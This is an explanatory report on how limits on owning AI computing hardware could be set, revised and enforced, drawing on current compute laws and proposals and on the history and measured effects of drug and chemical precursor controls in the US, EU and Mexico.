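# Limits on owning AI computing power: how to set, revise and enforce them as chips and algorithms improve

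## What would a limit on owning AI compute restrict, and why propose one?

A limit on owning AI compute (computing power) prohibits holding more than a set amount of the hardware used to train and run AI, or imposes duties on those who do. That amount is called a possession threshold. Governments have so far regulated AI mainly through what developers do with their hardware, especially how large a model they train. A smaller group of proposals would regulate possession of the hardware itself. Any possession threshold becomes outdated quickly because each generation of chips is faster and researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation.

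### Chips, operations and speed

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a network. Training means repeatedly running text or other data through the network and adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. This work consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions that can run side by side, so developers use chips that perform thousands of them at once. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the H100, which the American company NVIDIA released in 2022, has become a common standard for comparing them. Developers connect many such chips into a cluster to work on one task. The same kind of chip later runs the finished model for its users, which is called inference.

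Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point that the chips perform. They measure a chip or cluster in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it can perform each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car travels, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one NVIDIA A100, an older chip that runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

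The speed of an owner's chips multiplied by the time they run therefore limits how much training the owner can do. An H100 is rated at about 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which means each number is stored in 16 binary digits. At that full rated speed, clusters of different sizes would take the following times to reach the two totals that current laws use.

| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
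|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 12 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |

Real runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of rated speed, a plausible figure for a large run, every entry in the table must be multiplied by 2.5. Running the chips for longer also raises the ceiling. The owner of 1,000 chips can eventually reach 10^26 FLOP, although competitors will have trained better models by then.

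Regulators care about the total because it gives some indication of what a model can do. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as training compute increases, a relationship known as a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly, sometimes in jumps. Developers have still acted on the pattern by training models with more compute, and Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year since 2010.

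### Rules on training, on registration and on ownership

The compute laws now in force regulate the training of large models. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. That puts the model in a class with "systemic risk", whose providers must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and includes later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) in the total. Developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, according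 to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Neither law limits how large a model anyone may train.

A registration threshold instead requires anyone who owns more than a certain amount of hardware to declare it and accept monitoring, whatever the machines are doing. The United States briefly required the declaration but not the monitoring. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, the rule covered machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

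The order's cluster threshold was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s (10^20 divided by the speed of one H100). The order didn't specify a numerical precision, and at 8 bits an H100 runs about twice as fast, so about 50,000 would have been enough. The order also required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The owner of 10,000 H100s, a tenth of the cluster threshold, could pass that mark in about four months at full speed. The cluster rule therefore missed some owners with enough hardware to train a model that had to be reported. A Senate bill from the previous Congress, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, used the same 10^20 figure to define a "covered data center". President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records.

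An ownership cap goes furthest because it prohibits an owner from holding hardware above the threshold. No jurisdiction appears to have one for private owners of AI compute. American export controls come nearest, since they restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and some other destinations. But they regulate shipments, so a buyer inside the United States may own as many chips as it can afford and obtain.

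The strictest published proposals also stop slightly short of a cap on ownership. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime in which states prohibit training above a set total of computing power and move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the design from a 2025 draft international agreement, which sets that size at 16 H100-equivalents. Owners could keep their title to the chips, but they could not keep them wherever they liked or use them unobserved.

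All of these hardware rules apply to whoever holds the machines, so if a company rented 50,000 chips from a cloud provider, the provider would have to comply. Executive Order 14110 dealt with renters separately, through proposed rules that would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

### The bills of 2026

Legislators in Washington and California became much more willing to restrict AI during 2026, but their bills mostly concern development. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit systems that surpass human intelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has safety rules in place. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders's office, says the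 bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls for the same purpose, but it lists no limit on hardware. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the draft would require laboratories to open all their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, to the agency. This resembles the monitoring half of a registration rule, but it would apply to AI laboratories rather than to chip owners in general.

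The bill's prospects are unclear. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. By 11 November, with a Democratic majority about to take over, Wilkins found that it was gaining support but could not say whether moderate Democrats would back it.

Other bills propose different restrictions. Senate negotiators drafted a provision that would let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In California, the attorney general and a state senator proposed limiting the share of compute that the five fastest-moving laboratories may devote to AI that improves itself, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). This would limit how laboratories use compute,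 but they could still buy more chips every month. The bill closest to a limit on hardware, from March, would prohibit building new AI data centres, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). The ban would slow the growth of the country's total compute without setting a maximum for each owner.

Treaties are further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an April survey of monitoring and enforcement methods, found that international compute proposals were still concepts or in early negotiation.

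### The case for going after hardware

A rule on training only works if somebody knows that a training run is taking place. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none of them has built an independent technical means of checking. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count before anyone has trained anything. They sit in buildings and draw a lot of power, and a few factories make nearly all the best ones. Developers can also estimate a run's total FLOP in advance, but an outsider has to take the estimate on trust.

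Barnett argues that governments should start tracking AI chips now, even if they see no reason yet to restrict anything. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The parameters of the largest openly available models fit in about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and no state could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. A dangerous model therefore has to be stopped before or during training, when it still needs enough hardware to be noticed. Governments can do this only while they know where the hardware is, and Barnett thinks that the spread of chips to many small owners would be difficult to undo.

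The asymmetry between training and inference may not last. Developers have learned to get better answers by letting a model run for longer, which moves some of the important computation from training to inference, and Barnett grants that the line between the two could blur. Unlike a rule on training, a rule on chips covers both stages, but it protects less if small clusters become enough to do harm.

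This reasoning supports registration more directly than it supports a cap. A government that knows where the large clusters are and can see what they are used for already has most of what Barnett asks for. To justify making owners give up hardware, one must also believe that a determined owner would defeat the monitoring, or that the authorities would learn of a forbidden run too late to stop it.

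### Objections

The most obvious objection to a limit on owning compute is that it would restrict people it isn't aimed at. Climate scientists, chemists who simulate molecules and banks that model markets all run large computing jobs, and Ansari notes that power consumption alone isn't enough to distinguish their work from AI training. A threshold in training FLOP doesn't apply to that work, and it also exempts most universities and small companies, since a training run that crosses it costs millions of dollars. A possession threshold counts chips no matter how they are used, so lowering it would restrict more of these owners.

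Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, but their argument also gives a related reason for caution. They call training compute a crude proxy for risk, good enough to pick out models for a closer look but not to settle which safeguards those models need. Hardware is an even cruder proxy because it measures only what an owner could do, and they set aside rules on the "mere possession of computing infrastructure" as a separate type. By their reasoning, a duty to register large clusters is much easier to defend than a flat ban on owning them.

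Checking compliance also has drawbacks. Barnett expects tracking to cost relatively little today, but also describes a last resort in which states that distrust one another's monitoring switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm it, losing all the income from those chips. Even much milder checks reduce privacy. Barnett favours chips that must prove their location to function, and the cloud rules initiated by Executive Order 14110 would have required resellers to keep records of foreign customers' names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. Governments may also refuse to let anyone count the chips in a military data centre, to protect their own secrets.

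The hardest objection to answer is that a limit could concentrate power. To keep chips countable, Barnett would limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them towards renting from the cloud. A few very large companies, and the governments that supervise them, would then decide who gets to compute. Executive Order 14110, which contains the cluster rule, also told federal agencies to address "risks arising from concentrated control of key inputs". Barnett lists the growing political influence of AI companies among the things that could make future restraint impossible, yet some of those companies own the data centres that would benefit. A cap would disperse compute if it applied to everyone, but would concentrate it if licensed data centres were exempt.

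### An older attempt: precursor chemicals

The closest long-running attempt to limit how much of a useful good people may possess is the control of precursors, chemicals with lawful uses in medicine, industry or farming that can also be turned into illegal drugs, explosives or chemical weapons. Governments have controlled precursors on a large scale since a 1988 United Nations convention, using registers of traders, thresholds below which ordinary buyers are left alone, and criminal penalties for some who exceed those thresholds. They have had to decide how much is suspicious, whom to exempt, and what to do when producers switch to an unlisted chemical. Limits on chips would raise similar problems, but a chip keeps working for years, whereas a precursor is used up. Chemistry also limits how much of a drug a kilogram of precursor can yield, and nobody knows of a comparable limit on how much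 capability a developer can get from each FLOP.

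## How did chemical controls set quantity limits and exempt ordinary uses?

The international rules on drug precursors contain no quantity limits. Article 12 of the drug-trafficking convention that the United Nations (1988) adopted in Vienna requires governments to take "the measures they deem appropriate" to keep the listed chemicals out of illegal drug production. Governments had to set their own limits in grams and litres, and those limits differed widely.

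### What the 1988 convention requires

The convention lists precursors in two tables. Table I originally held six substances, including ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are ingredients of ordinary medicines. Table II held another six, including acetone and acetic anhydride, which industry uses in bulk. The UN has since added chemicals and moved some from one table to the other.

Most duties are the same for both tables. A government must monitor international trade in the substances, require proper labels and documents, and seize a shipment if it has enough evidence that the buyer intends to make drugs. Manufacturers, traders and retailers must tell the authorities about suspicious orders. The main difference is that a country importing a Table I substance can ask, through the UN Secretary-General, for the details of each shipment before it leaves.

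Governments have more freedom inside their own borders. Article 12 suggests that they license manufacturers and distributors and stop them from stockpiling more than normal trade requires. Such a rule would cap ownership according to the owner's needs instead of at a fixed number. The cap wouldn't go out of date, because it would rise and fall with ordinary business. But owners would be unsure how much they may hold, and officials would have to know the trade well to enforce it.

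The article doesn't apply to pharmaceutical preparations, and this exemption later caused the most trouble. It also exempts other mixtures if nobody could easily use or recover the listed chemical in them. That condition is usually read as covering only the other mixtures, so a cold remedy was exempt simply because it was a medicine.

### How American law counts a sale

Congress passed the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act a month before the UN adopted the convention. Under the act, a sale, purchase, import or export becomes a "regulated transaction" when the amount reaches the threshold for that chemical. The business must then verify the other party's identity and record the deal. It must also alert the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) if the quantity is extraordinary or the payment method is unusual. Importers and exporters must normally give 15 days' notice, though regular customers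 can qualify for a waiver.

American law now sorts the chemicals into two lists. List I chemicals are important to making controlled drugs, and List II chemicals may be used to make them, according to the DEA's *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006). The U.S. Code (2011) requires anyone who makes or distributes a List I chemical to register every year.

The eCFR's *Maintenance of records* (21 CFR 1310.04) lists the thresholds. For List I they run from 1 gram of propionic anhydride to 40 kilograms of N-acetylanthranilic acid. The List II thresholds are mostly much higher. The threshold for acetone is 150 kilograms for domestic sales and 1,500 kilograms for imports and exports, presumably because international shipments tend to be larger. Twenty entries on List I have a threshold and 22 have none. Ephedrine, pseudoephedrine, iodine and red phosphorus are among those without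 one, so wholesalers must record every transaction in them, however small.

The regulation's threshold applies to a customer's total purchases in a calendar month, to stop buyers from evading it by splitting orders. Suppose a company buys 600 kilograms of acetic anhydride on 3 March and another 500 kilograms from the same supplier on 20 March. Neither purchase reaches the 1,023-kilogram threshold, but together they do, so the supplier's duties apply. The count starts again on 1 April.

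A supplier with several branches must have a system to detect customers who spread their purchases among its branches. But the regulation doesn't require separate companies to compare their sales, so each total covers only what one supplier has sold. The regulation also makes an exception for domestic sales of acetone, toluene and 2-butanone, three very common solvents. Each sale counts separately, so sellers don't have to keep running totals for a large number of ordinary customers.

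For most mixtures, only the weight of the listed chemical counts towards the threshold, but for five solvents the weight of the whole mixture counts, so a seller doesn't need to work out how much solvent it contains.

### How pseudoephedrine medicines lost their exemption

The 1988 act exempted medicines sold lawfully under food and drug law. Pseudoephedrine was therefore regulated as a powder but not in decongestant tablets. Illegal methamphetamine producers turned to the tablets, and Congress narrowed the exemption in four steps. The tablet figures below are for a common 30-milligram tablet of pseudoephedrine hydrochloride.

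| Act | Change to the medicine exemption | Amount of pseudoephedrine | In tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Ends for products with ephedrine as the only active ingredient | No limit yet | – |
| 1996 | Ends for pseudoephedrine and for ephedrine combined with other drugs, except most blister packs in shops | Records from 24 g per sale | About 976 |
| 2000 | Blister-pack exception stays | Records from 9 g per sale | 366 |
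| 2005 | Blister-pack exception ends | At most 3.6 g a day and 9 g in 30 days | 146 and 366 |

Before 1993, dealers could sell ephedrine tablets in bulk, often by mail order, without recording who bought them. The Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act of 1993 brought those tablets under control and let the DEA end the exemption for other medicines if traffickers began to use them.

Producers then switched to pseudoephedrine and to products that combined ephedrine with another drug. Congress responded in 1996 with the Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act, but it didn't want to make shops keep records on everyone who bought cold medicine. The act required no record for retail sales below 24 grams, or for sales in blister packs, the plastic sheets that hold each tablet separately, as long as a package held no more than 3 grams. Lawmakers thought few illegal producers would unwrap thousands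 of tablets by hand.

Small illegal laboratories kept buying from ordinary shops, so in 2000 Congress cut the threshold to 9 grams per sale. Shops could still sell more if they registered and kept records, but the DEA found that most refused larger sales instead, so the threshold worked much like a sales limit. Only two businesses in the country had registered as retail distributors. A registration threshold can therefore become a cap when the paperwork costs more than the extra business is worth. That is less likely for a cluster of AI chips costing hundreds of millions of dollars, because the paperwork would cost very little by comparison.

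The threshold also did little about blister packs, which accounted for much of what shops sold. Congress decided that the existing limits weren't enough to stop people from buying the products to make methamphetamine. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, signed in March 2006, set maximum amounts. A shop may sell one person no more than 3.6 grams of each chemical in a day, no matter how many separate purchases are involved. A buyer may not knowingly purchase more than 9 grams at retail in 30 days. Mail-order sellers and temporary stalls may sell one customer up to 7.5 grams in 30 days.

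These amounts are generous for one patient but can be too small for a household. American packaging generally tells adults to take no more than eight 30-milligram tablets a day, or 240 in 30 days. The tablet table in the DEA's *General Information Regarding the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005* (2006) lists 9 grams as 366 tablets, about 50% more. A parent buying for two adults on the full dose would need 480 tablets, which is over the limit.

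The 2005 act also requires shops to keep the medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check the buyer's photo identification, and keep a signed log of each sale for at least two years. The only sales they don't have to log are those of a single package with no more than 60 milligrams of pseudoephedrine, enough to treat a traveller's blocked nose. Shops no longer have to register as chemical distributors to sell the medicines, but they must train their staff and certify to the government that they have done so.

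The 9-gram figure from 2000 was the size of a single sale that required a record, and it later became the most that a person could lawfully buy in a month. Besides the number itself, how strict a limit is depends just as much on the period it covers and what happens to someone who exceeds it.

### The European categories

The EU carries out the convention through two regulations, one on trade inside the Union and the other on trade with the rest of the world. Both sort chemicals by how essential they are to making drugs and how widely they are lawfully traded. Category 1 holds the chemicals that form the core of a drug's molecule, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Category 2 chemicals are less sensitive, and Category 3 consists of bulk chemicals such as acetone and toluene.

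The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 273/2004* (2004), which covers the internal market, regulates possession as well as sale. A company or person needs a licence to possess any amount of a Category 1 substance. Both users and sellers of acetic anhydride and red phosphorus (subcategory 2A) must register. For the rest of Category 2, only sellers must register, and trade in Category 3 within the EU requires neither a licence nor registration. The EU asks industry to monitor many other chemicals voluntarily. These have been used to make drugs, but their lawful trade is so large that the EU considered full controls an unnecessary obstacle.

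The regulation sets exempt quantities only for Category 2, as yearly totals. The comparable American thresholds for domestic sales apply to one customer over a month.

| Chemical | American threshold, per month | EU exempt quantity, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acetic anhydride | 250 gallons (946 litres) | 100 litres |
| Potassium permanganate | 55 kg | 100 kg |
| Anthranilic acid | 30 kg | 1 kg |
| Phenylacetic acid | 1 kg | 1 kg |
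| Piperidine | 0.5 kg | 0.5 kg |
| Red phosphorus | None: every sale counts | 0.1 kg |

The United States sets a monthly threshold for acetic anhydride that is more than nine times the amount the EU exempts for a whole year, yet it exempts no red phosphorus, while the EU exempts a small amount. Both governments were trying to separate ordinary users from suspicious ones under the same treaty, so chemistry alone can't explain these differences. The thresholds also reflect what each jurisdiction's industry buys and how much paperwork its regulators would tolerate.

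An exemption can also remove some duties and keep others. A European seller who stays below the yearly amount needs no registration, customer declaration or transaction record, but must still report suspicious orders. In the United States, the duty to report unusual deals applies to regulated transactions, so it generally begins at the threshold. The European rule seems better suited to catching buyers who know the limit and stay below it.

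The EU's internal rules still exclude medicines, but since 2013 its rules on external trade, *Council Regulation (EC) No 111/2005* (2005), have covered medicines that contain ephedrine or pseudoephedrine as a fourth category. Exporters of these medicines need an authorisation for each shipment, and the authorities must notify the destination country first, but exporters don't need the licence required for Category 1. The United States, by contrast, closed the exemption for pharmacy sales.

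### Limits on concentration instead of quantity

Explosives precursors are a harder case, because many of them have been ordinary household or garden products and a small amount can be dangerous. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bars members of the public from acquiring, possessing, using or bringing into the EU any product that contains a restricted substance above a certain concentration. It does not limit how much of a weaker product they can own.

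A country may license private individuals to hold stronger products, but only up to a second, higher limit. Hydrogen peroxide, for example, is freely available up to 12 per cent by weight. A licence can allow concentrations up to 35 per cent, and private individuals may not have anything stronger. The European Union explains that above the upper limit the danger outweighs the "negligible legitimate use", since weaker products or alternatives can do the same job. That argument is much harder to make for computers than for cleaning products, because a faster computer is usually more useful.

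Businesses and farmers can still buy the restricted products for their work, but they have to sign a statement. On the form in the European Union's (2020) annex, they provide proof of identity, the company's tax or registration number, its trade and the intended use. This exemption depends on who the buyer is, unlike the drug-precursor thresholds, which are based mainly on the quantity bought.

For mixtures that contain several chlorates or perchlorates, the regulation also requires the seller to add up their concentrations and compare the total with the limit for any one of them. Otherwise a manufacturer could keep each ingredient just under its own limit and still sell a product as strong as the banned ones. A limit on computing hardware would need a similar rule for an owner with several types of chip.

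### The tiers of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers substances ranging from nerve agents to chemicals that factories produce in thousands of tonnes. It sorts the most important ones into three schedules, from those with almost no peaceful use to those with a large commercial market, and applies lighter rules to many other organic chemicals. Governments collect declarations from their factories and pass them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit some of the sites.

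| Chemicals | Yearly amount that requires a declaration | Yearly amount that opens a site to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nearly any, but medical and research laboratories below 100 g are exempt | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

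The treaty deliberately reserves inspections for larger plants, because an inspection occupies a company's staff for days and may expose trade secrets, while a declaration requires only some paperwork. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold. The American precursor rules of the 1990s did not stagger requirements this way for shops, which had to keep records and register at the same amount.

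Schedule 1 also limits how much a country may hold at any one time, to one tonne of these chemicals in total for permitted purposes such as medicine or testing protective equipment. Most other limits on chemicals apply to the amount bought or made over a period, such as a customer's monthly purchases or a plant's annual production. Such limits suit chemicals, but chips last, so a monthly limit on purchases would let an owner gradually build up a very large cluster.

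The convention also exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical, but its negotiators left the exact limit for later. In 2000 the member states set it at 30 per cent for Schedule 3 and the less dangerous part of Schedule 2. They did not agree on the more toxic part until 2009, when they exempted mixtures with up to 1 per cent of those chemicals, or up to 10 per cent if the yearly amount stays below the inspection threshold. For the twelve years before that agreement, each government could apply its own limit for these chemicals, so identical factories in different countries could have different duties.

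### Licences, declarations and suspicious orders

A threshold only works if sellers know their customers. Under the EU's internal rules, a licensed supplier may sell a Category 1 substance only to another licence holder, who must sign a declaration stating its purpose, so everyone from the manufacturer to the final user is licensed. Before granting a licence, the authorities consider the applicant's competence and integrity, and they must check at least every three years that the holder still meets the conditions. Pharmacies, veterinary dispensaries, some public authorities and the armed forces can get special licences with no expiry date, which cover only their official duties.

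Suppliers of Category 1 and 2 substances must appoint someone responsible for the trade, keep their records for three years and send the authorities summaries of their transactions. A regular customer for a Category 2 substance can sign one declaration a year instead of one for each purchase, if it has bought the substance at least three times in the past 12 months and its orders match its usual consumption. The supplier therefore has to know what is usual, which it can judge better than officials can, although it also has a financial reason not to ask too many questions.

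The resulting register is small. The European Commission counted about 4,000 businesses with an active licence or registration in 2023, for chemicals used in medicines, batteries, plastics and many other products. Most customers for these goods never come near a threshold. The count excludes businesses that trade Category 3 chemicals only within the EU, because they don't have to register.

The Commission has proposed replacing both regulations with one, partly to cut this paperwork (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Two committees of the European Parliament backed the plan in November 2026 by 85 votes to four. Their version would require suppliers of some higher-risk chemicals to register above certain quantities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). Online marketplaces would have to check that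 a seller is authorised before publishing its listing.

### Notices before export

When a chemical crosses a border, the exporting country can check its own company but knows little about the buyer. The importing country may know whether the buyer exists and needs the goods. Pre-export notices let the importing country raise concerns before the shipment is approved. The EU sends a notice for every shipment of Category 1 chemicals and Category 4 medicines, and for Category 2 and 3 shipments to certain countries. Each notice lists the exporter, importer, final recipient, quantity and route. The destination country has 15 working days to reply. If it sends no warning by then, the exporting country may approve the shipment.

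The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the UN drug treaties, has run an online system for these notices since 2006. More than 160 governments have joined the system, called Pre-Export Notification Online (PEN Online). An official in the exporting country enters the shipment, and the importing country's authority can query it or object before it leaves. This is faster than the letters and faxes it replaced, but someone still has to read each notice and look into the buyer. Silence usually counts as consent, so the system offers little protection when the importing country has too few staff.

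### Real-time sales logs

The American limits on pseudoephedrine had the same problem of divided information on a smaller scale. A pharmacy could enforce the daily limit on its own customers, but not the 30-day limit of 9 grams, because its logbook didn't show what a person had bought elsewhere. Police could compare the logbooks of different shops, but only after the sales.

Many states therefore require pharmacies to use an electronic log, the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which manufacturers of the medicines pay for. Before completing a sale, the pharmacist enters the buyer's identification and the amount. NPLEx adds the amount to the buyer's recent purchases at participating pharmacies in all participating states, and displays an instruction to refuse the sale if the total would exceed the legal limit. A pharmacist who fears violence can override the refusal, and the system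 then flags the sale for the police. Federal law still allows paper logbooks, so a buyer's total omits purchases at pharmacies that don't use NPLEx.

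## Did limits on chemicals reduce supply, and for how long?

Some controls on precursor chemicals caused severe shortages of illegal drugs. Most of the research is on methamphetamine, and shortages of it usually ended within two years because producers found another supplier or method. The biggest shortages began when the authorities closed a large supplier. Limits on sales to ordinary customers eliminated many small laboratories but hardly changed how much of the drug people used.

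### The shortage of 1995

In mid-1995 the US government shut down two large suppliers that were selling precursors to illegal methamphetamine producers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compares drug prices, hospital records and arrests before and after the shutdown, mainly in California. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, admissions for drug treatment by 35 per cent, and use among people under arrest by 55 per cent.

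The price returned to its previous level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests took up to 18 months to approach their previous levels. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

Figures from Santa Cruz County (1998) also point to a real shortage. Methamphetamine emergencies rose in the first half of 1995 and fell in the second, when health researchers in several western cities reported that the drug was scarce. Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana didn't change, so users don't seem to have switched to those drugs.

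In a passage that Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*, Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the success to "a highly concentrated input supply market". Only nine factories in the world made ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. Dobkin and Nicosia doubted that governments could easily repeat the success with cocaine or heroin.

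The best AI chips also come from a few factories, so governments could cut off supply in a similar way. But chips last for years, so owners could keep running the ones they have.

### Successive American rules

James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu led much of the research on the effects of each new American law. They modelled the normal trend and seasonal pattern of a monthly series, such as hospital admissions, and then tested whether its average level shifted when the law took effect. In most of their studies, they also ran the same test on other drugs or neighbouring states, which the law should not have affected.

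*The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviewed twelve of these studies. The table gives their main results for methamphetamine. Admissions and arrests are for California, and purity is for the mainland United States.

| Products newly covered, and when | Hospital admissions | Arrests | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk powder, 1989 | −35% | −44% | −17 points |
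| Ephedrine-only tablets, 1995 | −48% | −51% | −68 points |
| Ephedrine combined with other drugs, 1996 | No change | No change | No change |
| Pseudoephedrine products, 1997 | −53% | −60% | −29 points |

Hospital admissions began to rise again six months after the 1995 rule and a year after the 1997 rule, according to a systematic review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* The review suggests that the 1996 rule failed because large producers made little use of the products it covered. The lower threshold for shop sales that took effect in 2001 also had no measurable benefit.

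The new rule took effect in August 1995, within a few months of the supplier closures, so monthly data can't separate their effects. Cunningham and Liu credited the rule with almost the same fall in hospital admissions that Dobkin and Nicosia attributed to the closures. But the price recovered within four months while the rule stayed in force, which suggests that the sudden loss of the suppliers mattered more.

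The 1989 law also covered chemicals that heroin and cocaine producers use. The price of heroin rose by 93 per cent and its purity fell by 40 per cent. The disruption lasted two to five years. Cocaine's price rose by 36 per cent, and the effects lasted one or two years. After the United States added sodium permanganate to its list in 2006, the price of cocaine doubled and the share of Americans reporting use in the past year fell by 32 per cent. Those changes had hardly reversed seven years later.

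Giommoni gives two reasons to doubt the cocaine results. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian field to an American street, yet the studies found an effect as soon as the rule began. Colombia also changed its strategy in July 2006, when a new defence minister put less emphasis on destroying crops and more on disrupting production and trafficking. Between 2006 and 2009, cocaine seizures rose by 60 per cent and laboratory closures by 26 per cent. Looking at prices in other countries could settle the matter, because nearly all cocaine comes from South America and a shortage of a key chemical there should have raised prices everywhere. Until someone checks this, the cocaine results are weak evidence that a chemical control can work for many years.

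### Limits on pharmacy sales

The state laws on cold medicines offer a better test, because 35 states introduced them at different times between 2004 and 2006. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013), a working version of a paper published the following year, compares states that already had a law with states that didn't yet. This removes the effect of anything that changed nationwide at the same time.

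Before the laws, police found an average of about 14 methamphetamine laboratories per state each month. The laws reduced that by about five, or 36 per cent. The number fell by 54 per cent for laboratories that could make between two and eight ounces at a time, but by 22 per cent for the largest laboratories, and that smaller fall could have been due to chance. With laboratories weighted by size, production capacity within a state fell by about 26 per cent.

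Users seem to have noticed very little. The price, which averaged $49 a gram, moved by less than $3, and purity rose slightly if it changed at all. Positive workplace drug tests stayed the same, and the estimate was precise enough that a change of more than 10 per cent is unlikely. Hospital drug tests and drug arrests did not clearly change either.

Police records include only the laboratories that police find. If the new sales logs helped officers find a larger share of them, the true fall was larger than 36 per cent. Several large retail chains also planned to apply the restrictions nationwide from about August 2005, which could have hidden some of the laws' effect. However, the 22 states that acted earlier showed the same pattern.

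The most likely explanation is that imports from Mexico replaced the lost production. A 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr, which Giommoni and colleagues summarise, estimated that the laws more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States. The import share then rose from around 60 to between 75 and 85 per cent in areas near the Mexican border, and from 40 to between 60 and 75 per cent in the areas farthest away. The extra imports prevented 62 to 83 per cent of the price increase that the laws would otherwise have caused. By July 2007, officials put the Mexican share of American supply at 80 per cent or more (The Washington Times, 2007).

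Stricter rules had the same weakness. Mississippi made pseudoephedrine available only on prescription in 2010, and seizures of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 50 to 77 per cent, depending on the study. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no effect on the drug's price and concluded that the law was unlikely to change drug use much, because production could move out of the state. Oregon's prescription rule of 2006 didn't reduce laboratory seizures, probably because earlier restrictions had left few laboratories to find.

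In their review, Giommoni and colleagues cite a 2021 study by D'Este as showing that larceny, burglary and assault rose by about 3 per cent after the state laws. But D'Este described the restrictions as curbing crime in an earlier working paper, so the review may have the direction wrong.

A limit on small owners of AI chips could fail in a similar way, because anyone who had to give up a small cluster could rent the same computing power from a large company or a provider abroad.

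### Mexico's restrictions

Once most of the supply came from Mexico, Mexican policy mattered more than American pharmacy rules. Mexico cut imports of pseudoephedrine in November 2005 to match lawful demand. In March 2007 it prosecuted the head of Unimed Pharm Chem de México, a company accused of importing the chemical illegally, and seized more than $200 million in cash. It began requiring prescriptions for the chemical that September and banned it almost completely in July 2008. James Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect on people entering treatment for methamphetamine.

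| Measure | Treatment admissions in Mexico | Treatment admissions in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Import limits, November 2005 | −12% | −11% |
| Company closure, March 2007 | −56% | −48% |
| Prescription requirement, September 2007 | No change | No change |
| Ban, July 2008 | −15% | No change |

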